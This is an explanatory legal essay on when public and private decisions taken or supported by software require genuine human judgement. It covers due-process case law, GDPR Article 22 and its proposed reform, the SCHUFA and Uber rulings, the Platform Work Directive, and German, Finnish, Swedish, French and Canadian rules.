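# Fully automated decisions and decision support: when procedural fairness needs a human to decide

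## What is the difference between a decision a machine takes and one it only supports?

Public authorities decide enormous numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a pension, who pays a fine and who may enter the country. Many authorities now use software for this, in one of two roles. In a fully automated decision, the result takes effect without any human judging that person's case first. A standard example is a speed camera that records a car and triggers a penalty notice. In decision support, software supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft, and a human takes the decision. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, which compares how legal systems handle the two, gives the example of an official who grants or refuses a social benefit after seeing an AI-generated score.

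A machine only supports a decision if a human judges the person's situation before the result takes effect. The usual vocabulary blurs this difference. For example, *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses "automated decision-making" both for a computerised checklist that guides an official and for a system that learns for itself.

Fully automated decisions are not limited to traffic fines. In 2020, South Africa introduced an automated vetting system to identify who qualifies for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court later found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

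### One claim under four arrangements

A warehouse worker with a damaged spine and severe anxiety might apply for a disability benefit. The law grants it to people whose medical condition keeps them from any substantial paid work for at least a year, which is roughly the American test.

In the first arrangement, an officer decides alone. She reads the form and the doctors' reports, perhaps calls the worker in, and grants or refuses the claim. Ideally, she can change the outcome, hears the worker, and answers for the result with her agency's backing. But in New York in the late 1960s, a caseworker investigated welfare recipients, a supervisor approved ending their benefits, and a higher official reviewed the file on paper. Recipients never met the person whose decision counted, even though humans did all the work.

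Suppose the officer opens the file and sees a software estimate that the worker has a 22 per cent chance of meeting the test. Formally, she still hears him, decides and answers for the decision, but her incentives have changed. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an official who departs from a score should explain why, while one who agrees can simply cite the algorithm's criteria. That is good for the quality of reasons, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

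Under the third arrangement, the software issues a refusal that takes effect on the fifth day unless an officer overrides it, meaning that she replaces the result before then. If she opens one file in twenty, nineteen claimants receive fully automated decisions and the twentieth receives something close to a supported one, even though the same office handles them all under the same rules. The worker's own account reaches a human only if somebody opens his file. In a variant that Ferrari Zumbini reports from Austria, the claimant can halt the automated process before it ends and ask for a human assessment.

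In the fourth arrangement, the software decides, and no human considers the case unless the worker appeals. The reviewer may then listen carefully and have full power to change the outcome, but the worker has already gone without the money.

Legal responsibility is nearly the same in all four arrangements. A Spanish statute of 2015 attributes automated acts to the public authority even where no civil servant took part, and Ferrari Zumbini finds wide agreement that the responsible official answers for the decision as if he or she had made it in person. The arrangements do differ in whether anyone can explain the result. The officer working alone can explain how she interpreted the psychiatrist's letter. In the fourth arrangement, nobody interprets the letter until the appeal, so before then the agency can offer only its logs and design documents.

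### Presence, authority and judgement

Arguments about these systems tend not to distinguish between an officer being present, being allowed to change the result, and having thought about the case. In practice, some of these can be true without the others, and there are some clear examples from Australia.

Since July 2024, a digital tool has set the level of support for older Australians who need care, and the assessors who use it must accept its result. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had administered the system unreasonably, and raised the problem that assessors cannot change results they judge clinically inappropriate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The assessors are present and exercise clinical judgement, but they have no authority to act on it when they disagree with the tool. The government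 expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

A similar dispute surrounds the country's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. Under a plan that the government announced in 2025, staff would interview each person and a tool would generate the support plan and budget. Staff could not amend either, but could request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said this was not an automated system, because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate, replied that it was the very definition of one, because a human reduces automation only by having real power over the outcome. They are right about the main point, although whoever chooses the inputs has some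 influence over the output, and a determined assessor could probably steer it. But doing so would leave no honest reasons on the file, and would favour claimants who happened to get an assessor willing to do it.

Authority to change a decision can also belong to someone too remote from the cases to use it. Brennan and colleagues examined a version of the 2026 bill to automate parts of the scheme. Under that version, only the agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision, and the chief executive could not delegate the task. One person could consider at most a small fraction of such a caseload.

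An official can have full authority over a decision and fail to exercise it, even when no software is involved. Sales recalls a 1992 English case in which the Home Secretary had such authority but merely rubber-stamped other people's advice. In his view, an official who relies on software probably acts lawfully if she can show that her oversight was more than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data.

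*Human decisional control* is a person's authority and practical ability to decide an individual case, including against the software's output. An officer who must clear forty files in a morning may have the authority but not the practical ability. *Meaningful human involvement* means involvement by someone who understands the output, considers the case and can change the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions taken solely by automated means, so applying it requires a similar distinction between meaningful and nominal human involvement.

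### What makes a procedure fair

Procedural fairness concerns how an authority reaches a decision, whatever the result. It usually includes notice, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker, reasons, and a way to challenge the outcome. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court spelled out what these require when it examined New York City's procedure for stopping welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and let recipients send a written statement to the reviewing official, but it offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

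The Court held that this order of events violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Before cutting anyone off, the city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and let the recipient speak in person, confront adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, which ruled out anyone who had taken part in the decision under review, and had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. He also had to state his reasons, which could be brief.

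The opinion gives practical reasons for letting recipients speak for themselves at a hearing. Many could not write effectively, and even those who could had no way of shaping a written argument to the points the official thought important. Having the caseworker pass on the recipient's side was not enough either, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. An online form with fixed fields is even more limiting. It may have a field for how far the warehouse worker can walk but none for what happens to him on a crowded bus.

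Automation can also weaken the other parts of procedural fairness, such as notice. The Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, describes a tool that sorts couples planning to marry into those the Home Office will investigate for a sham marriage and those it will not. People affected by tools like this often receive only the letter at the end of the process, so they do not know that automation played any part and can hardly challenge it. Campaigners needed years of information requests to build a working picture of the tool. Software is better placed to be impartial because it has no stake in the outcome, although it can reproduce a bias in its training data. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, Sales notes, but a statute or fairness in the particular circumstances may require them.

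How much of this a person can demand depends on how much he stands to lose. The decisive fact in *Goldberg* was that welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so a recipient who is wrongly cut off has nothing to live on while he waits. The Court contrasted him with a blacklisted government contractor, who can usually survive the delay.

Six years later the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) turned that intuition into a standard test, in a case much like the warehouse worker's. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the authorities concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and stopped paying. He wanted a hearing first. To determine what process is due, the Court said, one weighs three factors:

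1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of an additional or different safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the safeguard would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It accepted that he might wait more than a year for a final decision, but reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty and that other aid was available to people who fell below subsistence. It considered the risk of error modest because the decision rested mostly on doctors' written reports, to which an oral hearing would add little. Hearings also cost money, which might eventually reduce the money available for deserving claimants. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the first argument speculative, noting that after the payments stopped the Eldridges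 had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

The Court assigned no weights to the factors in its test and said that more was at stake than a weighing of burdens, so the test is not simply a matter of adding a safeguard whenever the wrongful loss it prevents outweighs the burden of providing it. The inputs to the test also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process* (2020) argues that cuts to legal-aid funding have made representation at welfare hearings unlikely, so courts may need to weigh the factors again.

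The Court in *Mathews* said that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error across the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions. That favours software which does well on ordinary files and badly on strange ones. But the procedure it upheld relied on human judgement. A physician and a trained examiner assessed each claimant, a federal examiner checked their work, and the claimant could see the evidence and answer it in writing before payments stopped. The Court was asked whether to add an oral hearing, not whether the agency could remove the human judgement, so *Mathews* is weak authority for the fourth arrangement.

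The test can still be used that way, by treating the officer's review of the file as the additional safeguard and asking how many errors it would catch and what burden it would add. Good numbers are hard to find. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent among appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court treated neither figure as decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

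### Bound and discretionary decisions

A decision is *bound* when the rules fix the outcome once the facts are known. It involves *discretion* when the law leaves room to choose between outcomes, or to judge whether an open standard is met, based on the individual case. Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary benefits. One goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a particular database, which a computer can check at least as accurately as a clerk. The other goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, and someone has to judge how likely that is.

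Most real claims mix bound and evaluative questions. The warehouse worker's claim depends partly on whether he has paid enough contributions, which is a bound question. It also depends on whether he can do "substantial" work, which looks evaluative, but judges have disagreed even about this. In Eldridge's case, the trial court thought the decision involved subjective judgements on conflicting evidence, while the US Supreme Court treated it as a sharply focused medical question. Classifying a decision therefore partly settles whether software may take it.

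Ferrari Zumbini describes how automating a discretionary decision moves the discretion to an earlier stage, the design of the system, rather than removing it. A hospital authority that automates its waiting list must fix in advance how much age counts against severity for every future patient. In the warehouse worker's case, somebody exercised discretion over his claim by choosing a threshold, perhaps years earlier and without knowing that he existed. English law has long limited such rigidity. An authority with discretion may adopt a general policy, but it must stay willing to listen to someone who says that his case is different.

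Australia's disability bill shows how much the distinction can matter. The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the automation provisions as covering some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments. Brennan and colleagues found that the bill as introduced went much further and expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, which to their knowledge no Australian statute had done before. The government then added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and the Australian Department of Health has since announced that the bill has passed. People can learn from a notice on a website that a system exists, but not how it assessed their own case.

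### Rules, predictions and language models

The kind of software also matters. *Rule-based* programs apply conditions written by people, such as awarding a set number of points if the claimant has enough contributions and cannot walk fifty metres. One can trace every result to a rule, but the programs are rigid, and the Legal Action Group observes that such tools exclude discretion by design.

*Statistical prediction* works from past cases. The Home Office's marriage tool is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many small decision trees, each fitted to historical data. Such a model's score describes a group. The worker's score means that about 22 per cent of past claimants who resembled him on the recorded variables qualified, and nobody has yet established anything about his own spine. Sales adds the moral objection that predicting people from past behaviour neglects their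 capacity to act differently.

*Language models*, the newest kind, generate text. They can read a psychiatrist's letter, ask a claimant follow-up questions and draft a decision with reasons. Brennan and colleagues doubt that even sophisticated AI can often assess individual circumstances with any nuance. Sales was more guarded, saying in November 2025 that AI was "certainly at the moment" poorly suited to questions such as whether a person is of good character. The objection that software cannot take account of facts its designers did not foresee is strong against a points table but much weaker against a system that reads free text. A different problem with language models is that the reasons they generate may not be what produced the result. Courts already distrust justifications that officials write after making a decision.

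How advanced a system is does not determine whether it makes the decision or only supports it. An agency can let a thirty-year-old points table determine the outcome, and use the most capable language model only to draft a letter for an officer to rewrite.

### Two claims about fairness

One view holds that some decisions are unfair unless a human takes them, and Sales makes much of the case for it. He argues that empathy and open-mindedness are human responses, and that part of the value of a hearing lies in the experience of being listened to by another human. He also wants people in the process who can reach a fair result where the general rule would produce a harsh one, above all in areas such as welfare and social housing.

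The rival view is that a well-designed automated procedure can be fair by itself, and the same lecture lists many advantages of automation. Software can apply a rule consistently and without whim across more cases than any official could keep in mind, and leave a record that a reviewer can check. *Mathews* also lends this view some support, since the Court said that a courtroom-style hearing is not always required, or even always the most effective way to decide.

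Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often an officer catches the software's mistakes and how often she adds her own, and better evidence could settle that part. The rest is about whether a human hearing is valuable only because it helps to get the answer right. If so, accurate enough software could replace the officer in the warehouse worker's case, but not if he is also owed another person's attention, however accurate the software becomes.

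## When does the law say that a human has really decided?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known attempt to draw this line. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds companies as well as public authorities, so the same rule covers a refused loan, a closed driver account and a stopped benefit. A separate 2016 directive contains a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

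### Article 22, word by word

A *decision* can include any measure that evaluates a person, not only a formal ruling, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law). Their examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

The word *solely* causes most of the difficulty. In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's national privacy regulators rejected a literal reading, which would let an organisation escape the article by having an employee click "confirm". In their view, an organisation cannot fabricate human involvement, and whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. Sales proposes almost the same test for English officials who rely on software.

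A decision has a *legal effect* if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses a benefit or turns a traveller away at the border. The regulators count an effect as *similarly significant* if it seriously alters a person's circumstances or choices, and their examples include decisions about credit, jobs, health care and university places. Most online advertising does not affect people this seriously.

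Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. For the warehouse worker with the damaged spine, only legislation is a realistic basis, because he has no contract with the benefits agency and someone who needs the money to live on can hardly refuse consent freely. How far an authority may automate his claim therefore depends mostly on national law, which varies widely. His file also contains health data. Article 22 is stricter about such sensitive data and requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

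When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that legislation authorises, the article requires only "suitable measures". Under a recital, the safeguards should always include human intervention, but recitals only guide interpretation and cannot override the articles. A government could therefore argue that it may automate a benefit decision without offering human intervention at any stage, although it would probably struggle to persuade a court.

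Even where all the safeguards apply, they operate after the software has decided. Article 22 limits when software may decide alone but never requires a human to take a decision, so its effect depends heavily on what "alone" means.

### "We only calculate the score"

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender turned down a loan applicant with a bad score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

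The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would be left without an explanation if only the bank's action counted as a decision. They could not demand one from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank did not know enough to give one.

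The Court also read the "right not to be subject" as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person complains. This settled a dispute over whether people have to invoke the right, which would make automation lawful until somebody objects. The prohibition therefore covers people who never learn that software was involved.

*SCHUFA* is a more radical judgment than it first appears, because a credit score can count as an automated decision even when a loan officer has full authority to ignore it. This can happen if she and her colleagues nearly always follow the score. However, the judgment does not define "draws strongly", its term for this kind of reliance, and the company SCHUFA responded that most of its clients regard the score as important but not usually as decisive on its own. Checking that claim requires looking at how each client uses the score.

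It is also unclear how far the Court's reasoning applies within a single organisation. Suppose the benefits agency itself estimates that the warehouse worker has a 22 per cent chance of qualifying, and its officers refuse nearly everyone with an estimate that low. The Court's broad notion of a decision would seem to cover the estimate. But the gap that worried the Court does not arise, because the same agency calculates the estimate, makes the final decision and must answer for both. A court could reach the same result more simply by finding that the officers add nothing to the estimate.

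### "A human checked it"

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took roughly that approach in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. The company said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialist staff investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

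The two judgments differed mainly in how much proof the judges expected. The lower court accepted a plausible description of a review process as evidence that a review had occurred, but the appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed in these drivers' cases.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola calculated a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver and used them in allocating rides. Each allocation seems minor on its own, but together they determine what a driver earns, and the court applied the rules on automated decisions to them. So an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by dividing a large effect into many small ones.

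### Software that filters before anyone looks

The courts in these cases knew which person and which outcome were at issue. Many systems have several stages, though, and it can be hard to tell which stage counts as the decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) analyses this problem and describes five complications for Article 22.

An employer might receive 10,000 applications, use software to reject 9,500 of them, and have recruiters read the other 500 carefully. The hiring process as a whole involves humans, but nobody has seen any of the 9,500 rejected applications. Binns and Veale call attention to this kind of selective automation, where human input is adequate in general but absent for some people.

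It seems right to apply the test to each person, since Article 22 gives the right to individuals and a rejected applicant gains nothing from the attention that others received. The regulators' 2018 guidelines support this reading. In their example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, and the initial sift counts as fully automated decision-making even though humans choose from the shortlist. The guidelines also accept that such a sift may be necessary for a contract, because no staff could read every application.

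It is harder to judge whether an effect is significant when software refuses nobody and only decides who gets a closer look, as with the Home Office tool that sorts engaged couples for sham-marriage investigations. The sorting does not harm couples the tool lets through, but those it selects could face anything from a few weeks' delay to a refusal, which a human would decide. If significance depends on what eventually happens to each couple, the authority cannot know in advance whether it needs a legal basis for running the software. If any possible effect counts, the article covers a huge amount of routine triage. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic systems.

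Software can also narrow the options that reach the human. A housing officer might choose freely among five families that a program has shortlisted, but she exercises no judgement about the families it left out. The Australian plan for disability support would have left staff even less choice.

*SCHUFA* has since resolved part of this by establishing that an early automated step can be the decision. The ruling is most useful where the human who acts later almost always follows the software, and less useful for triage, where the software recommends no outcome and the humans who take over may well disagree about the case.

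### How other laws define human involvement

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act makes explicit a test that EU regulators and judges had to infer from the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful.

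In its guidance, the UK's data protection regulator says that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. An officer who has only the score and the data that went into it has no other factors to consider, so her involvement may not meet this standard however hard she thinks.

But the definition now matters much less in the UK. Organisations no longer need one of the three special justifications to automate most significant decisions. They must tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older style of restriction still applies to sensitive data, so it would protect the warehouse worker, whose claim depends on medical evidence. It would give little protection to someone whose housing application contained only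 an income and an address.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

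An earlier Californian draft would have covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human's decision by serving as a key factor in it, but the regulator dropped this wording in 2025. That wording was close to the test in *SCHUFA*, so California and the EU now differ on an important case. Suppose a loan officer understands a credit score, reads the rest of the file, has authority to depart from the score and nearly always follows it. She has probably made the decision herself under Californian law, whereas under EU law the credit agency may have made it.

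The Californian rules do not require a human to make the decision either. They give consumers notice, access to information and, in many cases, a chance to opt out, though a business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting consumers appeal to a human. The rules apply only to businesses, so they do not cover a state benefits office.

### Oversight is not the same as deciding

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

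None of this means that a human takes each decision. An agency could let software settle thousands of claims a day while a trained supervisor watches a dashboard, checks a sample of results and can halt the process. That might well be good oversight of the system, but the decision on every claim outside the sample would still be fully automated. The Act comes closest to requiring individual human judgement when a system remotely identifies people by biometric data such as their faces. Two people must then normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

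Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include benefits, employment and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

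The clearest contrast is the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through digital platforms, including drivers like those in the Uber case. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule has no exception for contract or consent. A platform therefore cannot let software fire a worker, even if it offers a good appeal afterwards.

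The directive also avoids some of the difficulty with "solely" by defining automated decision-making systems as those that *take or support* significant decisions about workers. Duties of transparency and oversight therefore apply even when a manager makes the final choice. The people who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them and be protected from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Few other rules on human involvement account for the possibility that an employee has formal authority but good reason to fear using it.

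Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline cannot simply rely on it against the platform. The directive also leaves open what a human must do to "take" a decision. If a manager looks at a recommendation to close an account for thirty seconds and then accepts it, a court will need something like the Amsterdam test to decide whether the platform has complied.

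### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. The new article would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may take them. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

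Replacing the right with a list of permissions keeps the three exceptions, and a decision that fits none of them remains unlawful. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they have less reason to do so when the text starts from what is allowed.

The change to the contract exception matters more. At present the exception applies if the *decision* is necessary for a contract. A bank can hardly lend money without deciding whether to lend it, so on a literal reading the exception would cover every loan. The regulators instead require that *automating* the decision be necessary, and they say it is not if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive alternative. Under the Commission's wording, the literal reading would prevail. According to the accompanying recital, an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive,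 but it would no longer have to compare any of them with a decision made by a human.

One reasonable argument for the change is that a human could take almost any of these decisions given enough staff and time, so a strict test might leave the exception with no practical use. The Commission presented its wording as a gain in legal certainty, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that companies could justify automated decisions more easily wherever a contract was involved. The regulators' recruitment example suggests a middle course, in which the number of cases can make automation necessary but convenience cannot. The Commission's text does not allow for that distinction.

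In February 2026 the Council's first compromise draft deleted the proposed change to Article 22, which would have left the article as it was. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators to reject any reopening of the article, but the governments reopened it two months later. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the next draft, says that several delegations had asked for a text on Article 22. The new draft kept the article in the form of a right with limited exceptions. But its recital carried over the Commission's main point that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it.

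The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took the same approach. It also restated the safeguards of human intervention, a chance to be heard and a right to contest the decision. This corrected a drafting error, since the Commission had replaced the paragraph containing the three exceptions but left the safeguards referring to its old number.

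The governments did not adopt the June draft. Germany and seven other states asked for more time to assess the whole package, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech trade association. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but the German objections in Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but not automated decisions. The June draft indicates the direction of the governments' compromise on Article 22, though the October position may word it differently.

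Some supporters of reform dislike this way of legislating. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council was trimming the statute while it "fattens the recitals", thereby giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. The complaint was about the whole package, but it fits the treatment of the contract exception well. Companies can cite a rule that has been moved into a recital, but a court is still fairly free to disagree.

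Parliament has not yet taken a position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed to the privacy parts of the package. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then. EU leaders had wanted agreement by the end of 2026. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

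### Token humans and invisible ones

None of these drafts would remove the incentive that the word "solely" creates. An agency that lets software refuse the warehouse worker's claim needs a law that authorises this and provides safeguards. Article 22 requires neither if an officer approves the refusal and a court accepts her involvement as real. The agency therefore benefits considerably from employing someone to approve the software's decisions, and this costs least when that person spends little time on each file.

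A claimant can rarely tell whether a human really decided. The GDPR's express duty to inform people about automated decision-making applies to decisions covered by Article 22. An organisation that classifies its decisions as human will conclude that the duty does not apply, so the people best placed to challenge that classification may never learn of it.

Requiring *meaningful* involvement deals with the most obvious tokenism, but it is harder to establish whether an employee thought about a file than whether she opened it. Statistics on how often officers override the software do not settle the question. An override rate of 20 in every 1,000 results could mean that the software made 20 mistakes and the officers caught them all, or that it made 100 and they missed 80.

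Other evidence is more informative. An officer with forty files in a four-hour morning has six minutes for each, which is too little to read a stack of psychiatric reports. Logs can show whether she opened the reports at all. An auditor could add files with deliberate errors and count how many the officers notice, which would distinguish the two offices in the example quite quickly. An outsider can also examine staff training, written reasons and the treatment of people who often disagree with the software, at least if the organisation cooperates.

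The law can compel some of that cooperation by placing the burden of proof on the organisation. The GDPR already requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, and Uber lost partly because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. Shifting the burden is probably the most workable answer to the verification problem in court. It does less for the many people who never sue, and a large organisation can learn to produce the right paperwork.

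Legislators can also make less depend on whether a human made the decision. Duties to tell people about software, test it and explain its role can apply whether or not a human has the last word, as the Platform Work Directive's "take or support" definition allows. An agency would then gain less by adding a token human approver. But if a rule reserves a decision to a human, someone must still be able to tell whether the human decided.

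## Which official decisions may be left entirely to software?

Article 22 leaves this question mostly to national law, and governments have used three tests to answer it. Under a *discretion* test, software may decide alone only if the rules leave no room for judgement. Under a *stakes* test, whether it may do so depends on how much harm the decision can do. Under a *direction* test, software may approve applications, but only an official may refuse them. Many countries combine the tests, and each test allows some automated decisions that one would expect it to prohibit.

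### Decisions that leave no room for judgement

The best-known discretion test is section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An authority may issue a fully automated act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. In German law, *discretion* is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order the demolition of a shed built without a permit. A *margin of judgement* concerns the conditions themselves, and exists where the law uses an open term and the courts largely accept the authority's reading of it.

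German courts recognise a margin of judgement in only a few areas, such as exam marks and appraisals of civil servants, and decide for themselves what most other open terms mean. For example, the authorities must ban a trader whom the facts show to be "unreliable". They have no choice about the ban, and the courts fully review what counts as unreliable, so on a literal reading the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement, though it is hardly mechanical. A computer may not close the business because section 35a also requires legislation that permits full automation, and there is none for this decision.

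Section 35a also does not govern taxes or social security, where the state makes a very large share of its routine decisions. The same reform gave these areas their own rules, which let software decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can give such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the tax return. The social security rule would cover the warehouse worker with the damaged spine, and a psychiatrist's letter is presumably reason enough for an official to look at the case. Ferrari Zumbini notes that German authorities that automate must also separately consider relevant material that their program cannot evaluate. The Spanish region of Aragon adopted a broader rule in 2021, banning automated acts wherever the decision requires subjective criteria. That rule would probably protect the unreliable trader too.

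Finland changed its law after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration was automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Since May 2023, Finnish authorities may automate a decision if nothing in the case calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. An officer could therefore decide whether the warehouse worker is able to do substantial work, and software could then check his contributions, calculate the benefit and issue the decision. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which rules out models that learn from past cases. The person must also be able to have a human reconsider the decision for free, unless it grants the whole request and affects nobody else.

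Sweden has no discretion test. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official may take a decision alone, several may take it together, or the authority may take it automatically. The authority largely judges for itself whether a decision suits automation, within its ordinary duties of objectivity and reason-giving and the limits of EU data protection law. The town of Trelleborg began using software to decide social assistance claims in 2017, although it was doubtful that local government law allowed this. Parliament changed that law in 2022. Social assistance is meant to secure a reasonable standard of living, which is a more open standard than Germany's section 35a would allow.

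In France, the limits depend more on the software than on the decision. A 2018 law allows fully automated administrative decisions, but the Constitutional Council ruled that authorities may not rely exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the program handled the case. Software may not decide alone on the basis of sensitive data, such as the warehouse worker's medical file, and a human must decide administrative appeals. According to Ferrari Zumbini, a decision is void if it does not disclose that an algorithm was used.

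The French rule leaves room for some machine learning, though people often describe it as a ban. Most statistical models learn from past cases once and then stay fixed until an engineer retrains them. If the authority checks and approves each new version, the model never revises its own rules. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle. An official can follow a single decision tree from top to bottom, but explaining how several hundred trees together produced one refusal is much harder.

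### Decisions that can do limited harm

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to most federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their impact. At level I the effects are usually brief and reversible, and at level IV they are often irreversible and permanent. In the 2023 version, systems at levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, humans had to intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

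The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the two highest levels. It also required that humans take part in quality assurance at levels I and II and be able to override the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes a human final decision at the two highest levels as the Canadian rule, but it cites the 2023 version of the directive.

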